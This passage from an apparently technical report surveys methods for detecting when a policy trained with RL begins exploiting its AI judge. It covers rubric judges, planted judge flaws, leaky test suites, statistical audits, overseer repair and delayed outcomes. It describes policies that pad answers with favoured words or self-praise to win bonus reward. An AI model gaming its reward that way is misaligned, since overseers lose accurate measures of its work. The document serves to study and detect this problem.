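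The judges without the rubric were told to count false claims, to mark long lists with errors below shorter, accurate answers, and to score conciseness, among other qualities. These instructions favored concise, accurate answers, so someone who wants exhaustive ones might disagree with the overall verdict. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, and the researchers separately found that incorrect claims became more common as training continued. The evidence linking this to the rubrics is a correlation, because the researchers did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric for comparison.

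Even without a written rubric, a simulated overseer can have gaps, for example if the original labelers never checked citations. A stronger model that predicts the same labelers' verdicts would have the same gaps. At least some of the reference verdicts should therefore come from a judge that is asked the question the developer cares about, worded differently from the overseer's question.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

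Panels are expensive because three frontier models must judge every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It compares the policy's normal answers with the answers it gives when it can read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each of those answers is under the same policy, once with the rubric and once without it:

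gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If an answer averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. The measure works because models can often follow criteria they would not think of themselves. Given the rubric, even the untrained model met about 75% of the medical criteria by the panel's count, more than training ever achieved without the rubric. Answers written with the rubric stayed about as good throughout the weak-judge runs, so they were a stable point of comparison.

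Across the four main runs, the correlation between this gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end. Under the weak judge, it levelled off or widened partway through, and it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

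The benefit was modest in the medical runs with the weak judge. Stopping at the training judge's highest score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's score, depending on policy size, while stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13%. The measure also shows only when improvement has stalled, not which passes are false or how many there are.

An extrapolated overseer poses a further difficulty because it may give a verdict without written criteria for the policy to read. A developer could instead tell the policy to write for the imagined evaluator, but the policy would then aim at its own idea of that evaluator. If that idea shares the overseer's misconceptions, the gap could close steadily while the answers get worse.

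### Dating the start of exploitation

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit its judge, so it is hard to tell whether a detector is early or late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test environment called CHERRL in which the researchers choose the judge's flaw. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another checks for a specific feature. If the feature is present, the reward goes up by 0.5:

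reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The four features were particular words, a particular layout, a reassuring tone and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, for example by filling its answers with the word "empower" or ending them with remarks about how well they met the request.

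Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation with two measures. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the reward and the rubric score. *Shortcut prevalence* is the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, as identified by fixed text patterns. An answer with a middling rubric score can reach 0.99 if it earns the bonus. The researchers average both measures over five steps and find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They repeat this for all 12 combinations of a reward gap threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and a prevalence threshold (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%). The most common of the 12 resulting steps is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

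A reward gap of 0.10 means a fifth of all answers earn the bonus. Neither measure requires the rubric score to fall, so the rule identifies when the shortcut spread, not when the answers got worse. Researchers must know the flaw in advance to use either measure, so the rule is useful for testing detectors, but a developer cannot apply it to an ordinary run.

The researchers tested their own method, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It sees the step number, the question, the answer, the total reward and the rubric, but not the separate scores. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps and narrows down when it began to spread. The comparison methods included the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus, and a fixed monitor that looks at three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced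 steps. The table gives the onset step that each method reported.

| Flaw and dataset | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Words, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Layout, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Words, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
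| Tone, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |
| Total distance from reference onset | | 120 | 274 | 217 (three runs) |

The agent's dates were at most six steps outside the reference range, and checking a run cost about five cents. The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. It labelled the tone flaw as padding with commentary, and one of the word flaws as excessive length, although it had noticed the phrase responsible.

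These results show that an agent can identify when exploitation happened in a run that contains it. All six scored runs contained exploitation, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a policy that was simply improving. The agent also worked on finished logs, where it could compare the beginning of a run with the end, which a developer watching a live run can't do. Finally, the planted flaws left visible traces in the text. If an overseer passes proofs with a subtle gap, the agent would have to find the gap itself.

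CHERRL also showed which flaws a policy exploits early. Before exploitation began, the researchers measured whether each feature appeared more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The policy began exploiting the three features most strongly linked to success between steps 68 and 116, but took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers. The exposure measure from pre-training tests would not capture this link. The early flaws are also the hardest to recognize from a pass rate, because use of the shortcut and real skill grow together at first.

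A reference judge may also reward the shortcut. After training with the self-praise flaw on VerInstruct, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the flaw. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, it scored higher with the flaw (10.5) than without it (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that this language model rewards some of the same habits as the flawed reward. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as a reference would have concluded that the flawed reward produced the better policy.

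### False reward that does not grow

A judge can pass a lot of bad work without becoming more lenient during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programs rewarded for passing tests. MBPP, a common set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

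Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks under both sets of tests, with five 400-step runs for each set. The runs with the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more training reward, but on held-out tasks the policies trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The false reward therefore inflated the training results but had little or no measurable effect on what the policies could do.

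Zhang found no upward trend in the share of rewarded programs that were false passes, which was 14.5% to 15.2% in one analysis and 8.82% in another. The original tests therefore inflated the pass rate but did not cause it to rise. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in the share either, although the analysis could easily have missed a moderate increase in one of them.

Part of the reason is how training assigns credit. When a right program and a wrong one both pass in the same group of attempts, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. All the credit goes to wrong programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups where anything passed. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training reinforced existing mistakes and did not teach the policy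 to look for weak tests.

It's unclear why false credit grew under the weak rubric judge but not here. The reason may be that a language-model judge can accept the same trick on thousands of questions, whereas a gap in a test suite lets particular wrong programs pass on only one task. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about general criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy everywhere with the same template. The studies also differ in model size, subject and length of training, so comparing them can't establish the cause. A simulated overseer is probably more like the rubric judge, because it applies the same learned habits of judgment to every question.

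Zhang also checked the reference, which few of these studies do. The study used written rules that a person had approved to classify all 2,821 programs that had earned reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed only 1,342 (48%) as wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or relied on a different convention. Counting every disagreement as a false pass would have roughly doubled the apparent leniency. A developer who finds a large gap between an overseer and a reference should have experts examine some of the disagreements before attributing them all to the overseer.

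### Combining the signals

The table assumes that P is rising and that the reference judges the same current answers as the overseer.

| Reference pass rate | Other evidence | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rises about as much as P | Exploitation rate is low and steady | Mostly learning, unless the overseer and the reference share errors |
| Rises more slowly than P | Exploitation rate is steady | Undecided, because two judges with fixed error rates can produce this |
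| Levels off | Exploitation rate and the number of false credits both rise | Growing leniency |
| Levels off | Self-internalization gap stops closing | A good time to pause and audit, though not a measure of leniency |
| Falls | Answers have changed a lot in length or style, and there are no expert labels | At least one judge's error rates have changed, but not necessarily the overseer's |
| Falls | Experts also pass fewer answers than at the earlier peak | Growing leniency, with answers getting worse |
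| Stays below P by a constant amount | The false share of passes is steady | Leniency that was there from the start, or a stricter reference, with real learning on top |
| Rises with P | Judges using different criteria prefer the untrained policy | The overseer and the reference both leave out something important |
| Rises with P | Experts find more bad answers among the passes | The overseer and the reference are making the same mistakes |

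## Repeating audits without using up the expert labels

Distinguishing several of those patterns requires expert labels from more than one checkpoint. But auditing at every checkpoint takes more of the experts' time, and each audit is another chance for random error to make the overseer look more lenient than it is. Also, once a developer uses audit scores to choose a checkpoint or an overseer, the score of the chosen one overstates its quality.

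### False alarms over a whole run

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. Twenty independent tests raise at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A common way to monitor a language-model judge is to compare its recent scores with human ones and repeat a significance test whenever a new score arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this method raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

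The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each audit. Suppose a developer has 600 labels for a run with twenty checkpoints and can tolerate 5% of passes being bad. At each checkpoint, experts label 30 passes drawn at random.

| Bad passes needed for an alarm | Chance of any false alarm in 20 audits | Chance that one audit catches a jump to 20% | Chance that one audit catches a rise to 10% |
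|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 88% | 35% |
| 5 | 27% | 74% | 18% |
| 6 | 6% | 57% | 7% |

With the alarm set at six, a jump in the rate of bad passes from 5% to 20% takes an average of 1.75 audits to catch, or about 52 labels, which is good enough for many uses. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 14 audits, so the run may be over before anyone notices.

### Pooling the evidence

Judging each audit separately wastes information, because five bad passes in each of three consecutive audits raise no alarm. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, combines evidence across audits. Here it could start at zero, add 8 for each bad pass, subtract 1 for each good one without going below zero, and raise an alarm at 36. These weights come from comparing a true share of bad passes of 20% with one of 5%. A bad pass is four times as likely at 20% as at 5%, and a good pass is 0.84 times as likely. The logarithms of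 those ratios are in a proportion of about 8 to −1.

Over 600 labels, this rule also has about a 6% chance of a false alarm. It detects the jump to 20% after an average of 42 labels instead of 52, and the rise to 10% after about 280 instead of 410. The gain is largest for the slow, moderate increases in leniency that separate audits miss.

*Anytime-valid* tests give a guarantee that holds however often the developer looks. They work like a bet against the claim that the overseer is good enough. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, multiplies the stake after each label by

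1 + λ(L − τ)

where L is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, τ is the tolerable share, and λ is the size of the bet. With τ = 0.05 and λ = 3.16, a bad pass multiplies the stake by 4 and a good pass by 0.84. If the true share never exceeds 5%, the bet makes no profit on average, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty, even if the run never ends. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) cites a proof that the best tests of this type, for any bounded outcome, all have this betting form.

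The guarantee makes detection slower when the overseer starts well and becomes lenient later. An overseer that is lenient from the start, with 20% of its passes bad, sets off this test after about 25 labels. If the jump to 20% comes after 300 labels, the stake has shrunk so much by then that an alarm takes about another 225. The usual solution is to restart the bet whenever the stake falls below its starting value, which turns the test back into a CUSUM. Under Cao's bound for the restarted version, the chance of a false alarm within m labels is at most m/A, where A is the alarm threshold. Keeping that bound to 6% over 600 labels requires an A of 10,000, and the test then takes about 63 labels to detect the jump. The CUSUM above is nearly the same test with A at 512. When labels are pass/fail and their number is fixed, a developer can calculate the false-alarm rate directly and use the lower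 threshold. The general bound is more useful when experts give grades, since the developer seldom knows how those are distributed.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave such a test powerless. If the true share of bad passes doubles to 10%, the bet above, designed for 20%, loses about 1.6% of its stake per label on average. Cao therefore spreads the stake over a range of bets.

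AI verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed for repeated audits, as they do for a single audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines language-model judges with randomly chosen human labels. In simulations, its error guarantee held even when all the judges failed on the same 8% of items, because it depends on the random human labels.

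Detection time also includes the wait for the next label. If experts label 30 passes at each checkpoint, a change just after an audit goes undetected until the next one, however good the test is. Cao proves that no rule can avoid this wait in the worst case if it uses only past labels to decide when to request new ones. Spreading the 30 labels over the interval between checkpoints shortens the wait without requiring more labels, and a CUSUM can process them one at a time.

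A signal that needs no expert labels could also trigger extra labelling. In Cao's design, a shift in a model's inputs starts intensive labelling, but the alarm depends only on the labels. This separation is sensible because input shifts predict harm poorly. When Cao moved an income-prediction model from California to two other places with shifts of similar size, its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, D.C., and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A harmless shift can also trigger requests for nearly every label. A policy's answers change throughout training, so a trigger based on any change in them would use up the expert labels quickly. A jump in the reference panel's exploitation rate would be a more selective trigger.

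### When the audit score chooses the winner

Suppose that 10% of passes are bad at each of twenty checkpoints, and the developer keeps the checkpoint whose audit of 30 passes found the fewest bad ones. There is a 58% chance that the best audit finds none. On average, the chosen checkpoint appears to have 1.5% bad passes, although it is no better than the other nineteen. All 600 labels are fresh and correct, and the bias comes only from picking the minimum. The same bias arises when a developer picks the best of several overseers or keeps the prompts on which an overseer scored well.

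Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same data is common elsewhere in machine learning. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives the example of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on that same data. The fix is to label a new random sample of the chosen checkpoint's outputs and report only that result. The old scores can still be used to choose the checkpoint.

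### Reusing labels that experts have already given

A developer can reuse old labels to compare overseers, because a new version of the overseer, or a new reliability setting, can judge the same stored answers. But the old labels don't cover a policy's new answers, and if the developer adjusts the overseer after each comparison, the overseer gradually overfits to the stored answers.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated data with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. They then selected features whose correlation with the label agreed in the training and holdout sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the 10,000-example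 holdout set and 50% on fresh data.

Their *reusable holdout* limits what each query reveals. The developer submits an estimate obtained from other data, such as the reference panel's estimate of the false-pass rate f. An algorithm called Thresholdout then

1. calculates the same quantity on the hidden expert labels,
2. compares the two and, if they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, returns the developer's own estimate,
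3. otherwise returns the hidden value with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget of corrections,
4. stops answering when the budget is gone.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out, even if each query depends on previous answers. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but it is very large even for a few queries. For 20 queries, one correction, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.1 million labels. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less noise. But its holdout still had 10,000 examples, and few developers will have that many expert labels.

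Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a mechanism for competition leaderboards that reveals even less. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so a competitor can't learn from small fluctuations. Blum and Hardt tested it with 4,000 labels by submitting random guesses and combining the ones that seemed to help. This badly distorted the scores on an ordinary leaderboard, but the Ladder's score stayed close to the truth. The Ladder also ranked 1,785 real entries to a contest on the competition site Kaggle almost the same way as the site's own leaderboard did.

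The Ladder's formal guarantee also requires more labels than a small audit has. Its bound is uninformative with 600 labels. About 4,200 would be needed for the twentieth published score to be within 20 points of the truth with 95% confidence, using a margin of 10 points. A more basic problem is that the Ladder tracks only the best result so far. It can help a developer choose among overseers, but it never shows that one has become worse, which is what a leniency check needs to detect.

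A third method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, better suits a small label budget. The developer asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether an overseer fails a test on the hidden labels, and the method allows a fixed number of failures. If the developer retires the label set after the first failure, the false-alarm chances of the tests add up, because every earlier reply is "no failure" and the developer could have planned for that in advance.

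For example, suppose an overseer is tested on 300 stored bad answers, the acceptable f is 10%, and passing 48 or more of the answers counts as failure. An acceptable overseer would fail less than 0.1% of the time, while an overseer with f = 20% would fail about 96% of the time. Twenty overseers in a row could take this test with at most a 2% chance of any false alarm. This works only if the developer sees nothing except pass or fail, and the result describes f only on the stored answers.

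Detailed feedback weakens all of these protections. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks through restricted leaderboards. When the leaderboard showed only new record totals, the attacker finished first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 48.5% of trials. When it showed results for each task, the figure was 95.2%. These attacks used thousands of submissions. The researchers note that ordinary leaderboard reuse has done little harm, including in a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. A developer who checks the hidden set twenty times faces less risk, but should still avoid publishing an overseer's hidden-set score for every subject and answer length. The risk also adds up when several training runs share a label set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number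 of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds.

If the policy answers the same 30 prompts at each checkpoint and experts label the new answers, the labels are new evidence even though the prompts are reused. Comparisons between checkpoints also become more precise because the difficulty of the prompts cancels out. However, the error due to which prompts were drawn repeats in every audit. If a fifth of all prompts lead to a bad pass half the time and the rest never do, this error accounts for about 44% of an audit's sampling variance, and an unlucky set of prompts could trigger repeated alarms. Fixed prompts are therefore best for measuring change, while estimates of the overall share of bad passes need new prompts, and the policy must never train on either set.

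### After an alarm

Training should pause after an alarm, since every further step may reinforce the problem. A second sample from the same checkpoint can test whether the alarm was due to chance, using few extra expert labels. Among 30 more answers that the simulated overseer passed, four or more will be bad 88% of the time if the share of bad passes has risen to 20%, but 6% of the time if it is still 5%. A second expert should also judge the answers that caused the alarm, blind and mixed with some that the first expert called good.

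A change in the mix of prompts can raise the share of bad passes even if the policy and the overseer stay the same. Suppose 2% of passes are bad on easy prompts and 17% on hard ones. If the share of hard prompts rises from one in five to four in five, the overall rate rises from 5% to 14%. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that a change in the mix of cases can similarly alter measures of how well a risk model tells good risks from bad. The developer can reweight the audit to the original mix and see whether the increase disappears. If it does, the overseer has not become more lenient on either type of prompt, but it may still be too lenient for the new mix.

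The overseer may also have changed, perhaps through an update or because of new material in its context. To check for this, Li uses a fixed set of *anchors*, answers with human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, this method identified an unannounced switch to another version of a judge in all 60 runs. But a frozen overseer can become lenient while its verdicts on the anchors stay the same, so stable anchor scores are no evidence against leniency. After an alarm, stable scores suggest that the policy's answers are the cause.

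Next, the developer needs to find out when the trouble began, which is possible only if the run stored its answers and the overseer's verdict on each. The usual first guess is the last point at which a CUSUM was at zero, and an agent that reads training logs, like the one Wang and colleagues tested, could suggest another for a few cents. Experts can then label stored passes by bisection, starting at the middle checkpoint and moving earlier or later depending on the result. With 50 labels per checkpoint and a cutoff of six bad passes, the chance of mistaking a 5% rate of bad passes for a 20% rate, or the reverse, is less than 5% at each step. Searching 16 checkpoints this way takes four steps and 200 labels, so a good first guess can save labels. If leniency grew gradually, the search finds only where it crossed the cutoff.

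### Going back and repairing the overseer

The developer can then return to a checkpoint from before the onset, repair the overseer and resume training. Ye and Benton tested repeated repair of this kind in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (preprint, May 2026). In their method, a policy trains against a cheap judge, an expert critiques the policy's latest answers, and the judge learns from the critiques before training continues.

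The "expert" was a stronger language model, so that the researchers could afford to measure the result. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each case the cheap judge was based on the same model as the policy. Training directly on about 100,000 expert scores raised the expert's scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered.

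| Task | How the judge learned from the expert | Share of the gain recovered | Expert labels, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | It did not | 8% | Checks only |
| Stories | Rewritten grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
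| Plans | It did not | 39% | Checks only |
| Plans | Rewritten grading instructions | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For the plans, a judge with rewritten instructions did no better than the unrepaired one. For the stories, almost all the benefit came from the first rewrite. Fine-tuning was much more effective. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores was still exploited within 200 steps after every update, but one trained only on the expert's written critiques did as well as one trained on both.

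The results give some support for going back to an earlier policy. Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse. After 350 steps of training, rewritten instructions generally couldn't restore the judge's original agreement with the expert. When they restarted training from the original model, judges from the second and third rounds of repair recovered the full gain, but the first-round judge, which had seen only the original model's answers, did not. So it may be best to keep the repaired overseer and discard the policy that exposed its flaws. Going back is not always necessary, though, because the fine-tuning runs in the table continued from the current policy.

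These experiments used ordinary language-model judges, two tasks and only one or two runs per method. The same expert supplied the critiques and measured the results, so reproducing a flaw in its taste would count as success. Ye and Benton limit their claims to work that experts can judge, but a developer would most want an extrapolated overseer for answers that experts can't judge.

### Dividing the labels between repair and checking

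Once a label has been used to repair the overseer, it is no longer held out and can't be used for checking. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) studies how to divide labels between improving a model and correcting its estimates. Both uses have diminishing returns, so it recommends some of each. The same label can also be used for both checking and repair if the checking comes first. Ye and Benton used 100 expert judgments at a time to check whether the policy had begun to get worse, then added them to the pool for the next repair. The repaired overseer then needs a new set of labels for checking.

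Their stopping rule shows how easily checking is neglected. Training stopped only if the expert's score fell by at least one standard deviation from the previous checkpoint. A slow decline can pass every comparison because each fall is small, whereas a CUSUM would add the falls together.

Rewriting the instructions, the method that needed fewer labels, also used most of them for checking. Each rewrite used only ten graded stories, but the researchers used 800 expert judgments to choose among candidate rewrites, and they report that measuring a judge's agreement with the expert takes on the order of a thousand. For stories, even the smallest version of fine-tuning needed 3,000 labels to start and 1,500 per round, and with too few labels it made the judge agree less with the expert. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning a judge with 3,349 human labels lowered its accuracy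 from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a small classifier that read the unchanged judge's internal states reached 75.3%. The fine-tuning recipe was untuned, so a better one might have helped, but a developer can't assume that a repair will improve the judge.

So a developer with 600 labels probably doesn't have enough to both fine-tune an overseer and check it. The developer can instead rewrite the overseer's instructions using a few critiques, and should use most of the remaining labels to test whether the rewrite worked. If experts find four bad answers among 100 newly passed ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad passes is about 9%, which rules out the 20% that caused the alarm but does not establish a return to 5%. The sample should include passes from the checkpoint where training resumed and from the policy after it has trained against the repaired overseer for a while, because a repaired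 overseer can look strict until further training leads the policy to exploit another weakness.

The original plan uses all 600 labels on routine audits and leaves none for any of this. If each audit checks 20 passes instead of 30, with an alarm at five bad ones, 200 labels remain in reserve and the chance of a false alarm over the run is about 5%. Each audit then has a 37% chance of catching a jump to 20%, down from 57%, so the average wait for an alarm grows from 1.75 audits to 2.7.

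## Checking the overseer against outcomes that arrive later

A repaired overseer can satisfy every expert who checks it and still be wrong, because experts can share its misconceptions. Some answers can eventually be checked against facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a predicted event happened, a program crashed in use, or a patient recovered. A *delayed outcome* is a fact of this kind that becomes known only after the overseer has judged the answer. Delayed outcomes can expose errors that the overseer, the reference panel and the experts all missed. However, they exist for only some answers, and they arrive slowly, so the policy has usually changed by then.

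### Choosing and recording outcomes

| Outcome | Evidence that accepted answers were bad | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved forecast | Events that the policy called likely happen less often than it predicted | One event is weak evidence about one probability |
| Replication | A larger repeat of a study does not find the claimed effect | Researchers repeat few studies |
| Bug found in use | Users hit a failure that engineers trace to the accepted code | A lack of reports may only mean that few people ran the code |
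| Patient result | Patients do worse than similar patients who received other advice | Luck and later treatment also affect the result |
| Formal proof completed later | A proof checker accepts a proof of the opposite claim | An unfinished attempt settles nothing |

Formal proofs come closest to certainty, but a proof settles only the formal statement, which may differ from the sentence the overseer accepted.

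The developer should save the overseer's verdict and confidence at the time of judgment, along with the question, the answer and the date. Asking again later doesn't replace this record, because a newer version of the overseer may have learned the outcome in training. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats a judge's validation as applying to the whole setup, including the model version, prompt, rubric and threshold, so the record needs these too.

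Before any outcomes arrive, the developer also fixes what will count as bad, who decides unclear cases, and the *horizon*, the age at which each answer gets its final score. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent, where a ticket counts as resolved if the agent does not hand it to a person and the customer does not return within seven days. Without a rule like this, a developer who hopes the overseer is fine can keep extending the horizon.

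Scoring then compares the saved confidence with what happened. Suppose an overseer passed 1,000 answers and 200 turned out bad. It was 95% confident in 600 of them, of which 60 were bad, and 75% confident in the other 400, of which 140 were bad. Its confidence implied 30 + 100 = 130 bad passes, so it was overconfident as well as often wrong. Its Brier score is 0.15, barely better than the 0.16 it would have scored by stating 80% every time. A developer who sent the low-confidence passes to experts would find some of the bad answers but miss the 60 that the overseer passed with 95% confidence.

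### Bad answers that take longer to fail

Good and bad answers often resolve at different speeds. A correct program may pass its acceptance tests within a month, while a subtle bug may take half a year to cause a visible failure. Suppose the 800 good passes resolve after 30 days on average and the 200 bad ones after 180, with both delays exponentially distributed. The share resolved by day t is 1 − e^(−t/30) for good passes and 1 − e^(−t/180) for bad ones.

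| Days since the passes | Good passes resolved | Bad passes resolved | Bad share of resolved passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 506 | 31 | 6% |
| 90 | 760 | 79 | 9% |
| 180 | 798 | 126 | 14% |
| 365 | 800 | 174 | 18% |
| 540 | 800 | 190 | 19% |

At day 30, only about 6% of the resolved passes are bad, although the true share is 20%. Most of the bad passes are still unresolved, and about 37% of the unresolved passes are bad. Because of this bias, if the developer compares last month's passes with those from six months ago, the bad share will seem to have fallen from 14% to 6%, even if nothing has changed.

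The simplest remedy is to follow fixed cohorts. The developer takes every pass from one week, waits until all of them reach the horizon, and counts failures as a share of the whole cohort, including passes that have not resolved. Cohorts of the same age are comparable as long as the delays stay the same. Measuring the true failure rate requires a long wait, because only 95% of the bad passes have failed by day 540.

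The alternative is to model the delay. Online advertisers have worked on this for years, because a person who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) points out that no click can ever count as a definite failure if a purchase could still follow. Bugs have the same structure, since code that has not failed yet may fail tomorrow. The basic relation is

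share of passes that have failed by age t = (share that are bad) × (share of bad passes that fail by age t)

If 15.4% of bad passes in older cohorts failed within 30 days, the 31 failures in the new cohort imply about 31 / 0.154, or 200, bad passes. This estimate is available a year and a half sooner, but it is rough, because chance alone would move it between about 135 and 265.

The result also depends on the delay curve. If the developer assumes that bad passes take an average of 90 days to show up as failures, instead of 180, the same 31 failures imply only about 108 bad passes. The earliest model of this kind, by Chapelle, assumed exponential delays. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) calls this a strong assumption that may not fit real delays. Later models estimate the curve from the data. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction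 for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) describes another method, which treats only labels older than some window as reliable and uses them to correct the recent ones.

All of these methods assume that new bad answers fail about as quickly as old ones did, and training against an overseer can break this assumption. When well-hidden errors replace plain ones, failures will probably take longer to appear. Suppose the number of bad answers the overseer passes doubles from 200 to 400, and their average time to failure doubles to 360 days. In the first 30 days, 32 of them will fail, compared with 31 before, so the early count barely shows that the overseer has become twice as lenient. By day 180, 157 will have failed, compared with 126 before, so the developer should keep following old cohorts after making an early estimate.

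### Rejected answers have no outcomes

Nobody runs the code that an overseer rejects, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. This is the *selective labels* problem, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, no one can see whether that person would have failed to appear in court. Medicine has a much older name for a related problem, *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that a test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test.

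Outcomes for passed answers alone barely constrain the false-pass rate f, as with an expert audit limited to accepted answers. If the overseer that gave the 1,000 passes also rejected 250 answers, f could be anywhere from 44% to 100%, depending on how many of the rejected answers were bad, and waiting longer does not narrow that range.

Reweighting can correct an audit that oversamples some answers, but it can't fill this gap, because an overseer with a fixed threshold never passes an answer below it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) instead extrapolates from the accepted cases to the rejected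 ones. For an overseer, this assumes that rejected answers fail for the same reasons as accepted ones, which is doubtful because the overseer rejected them for a reason.

When it is safe, as with code in an isolated test environment but not with medical advice, the developer can act on a random sample of the rejected answers, just as experts label some of them in an audit. If 35 of 50 turn out bad, f is about 53%, and even this small sample narrows its range to between about 49% and 58%.

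Using different overseers can also supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker may accept a case that another would reject. If the developer assigns answers at random to a strict and a lenient setting of the same overseer, the outcomes from the lenient setting show how answers that the strict one would reject turn out. The outcomes of answers that both settings reject remain unknown, and the developer may have to ask experts to estimate them. A medical study of recovery after brain injury, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), does this for patients whose treatment made the outcome impossible to observe, and it scores them separately from patients with known outcomes. The separation is sensible because an expert's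 guess can repeat the misconception that the outcomes were supposed to expose.

Forecasts of public events avoid most of this problem. An election takes place whether or not the overseer accepted a prediction about it, so the developer can score rejected forecasts too.

### Whether a higher score leads to better outcomes

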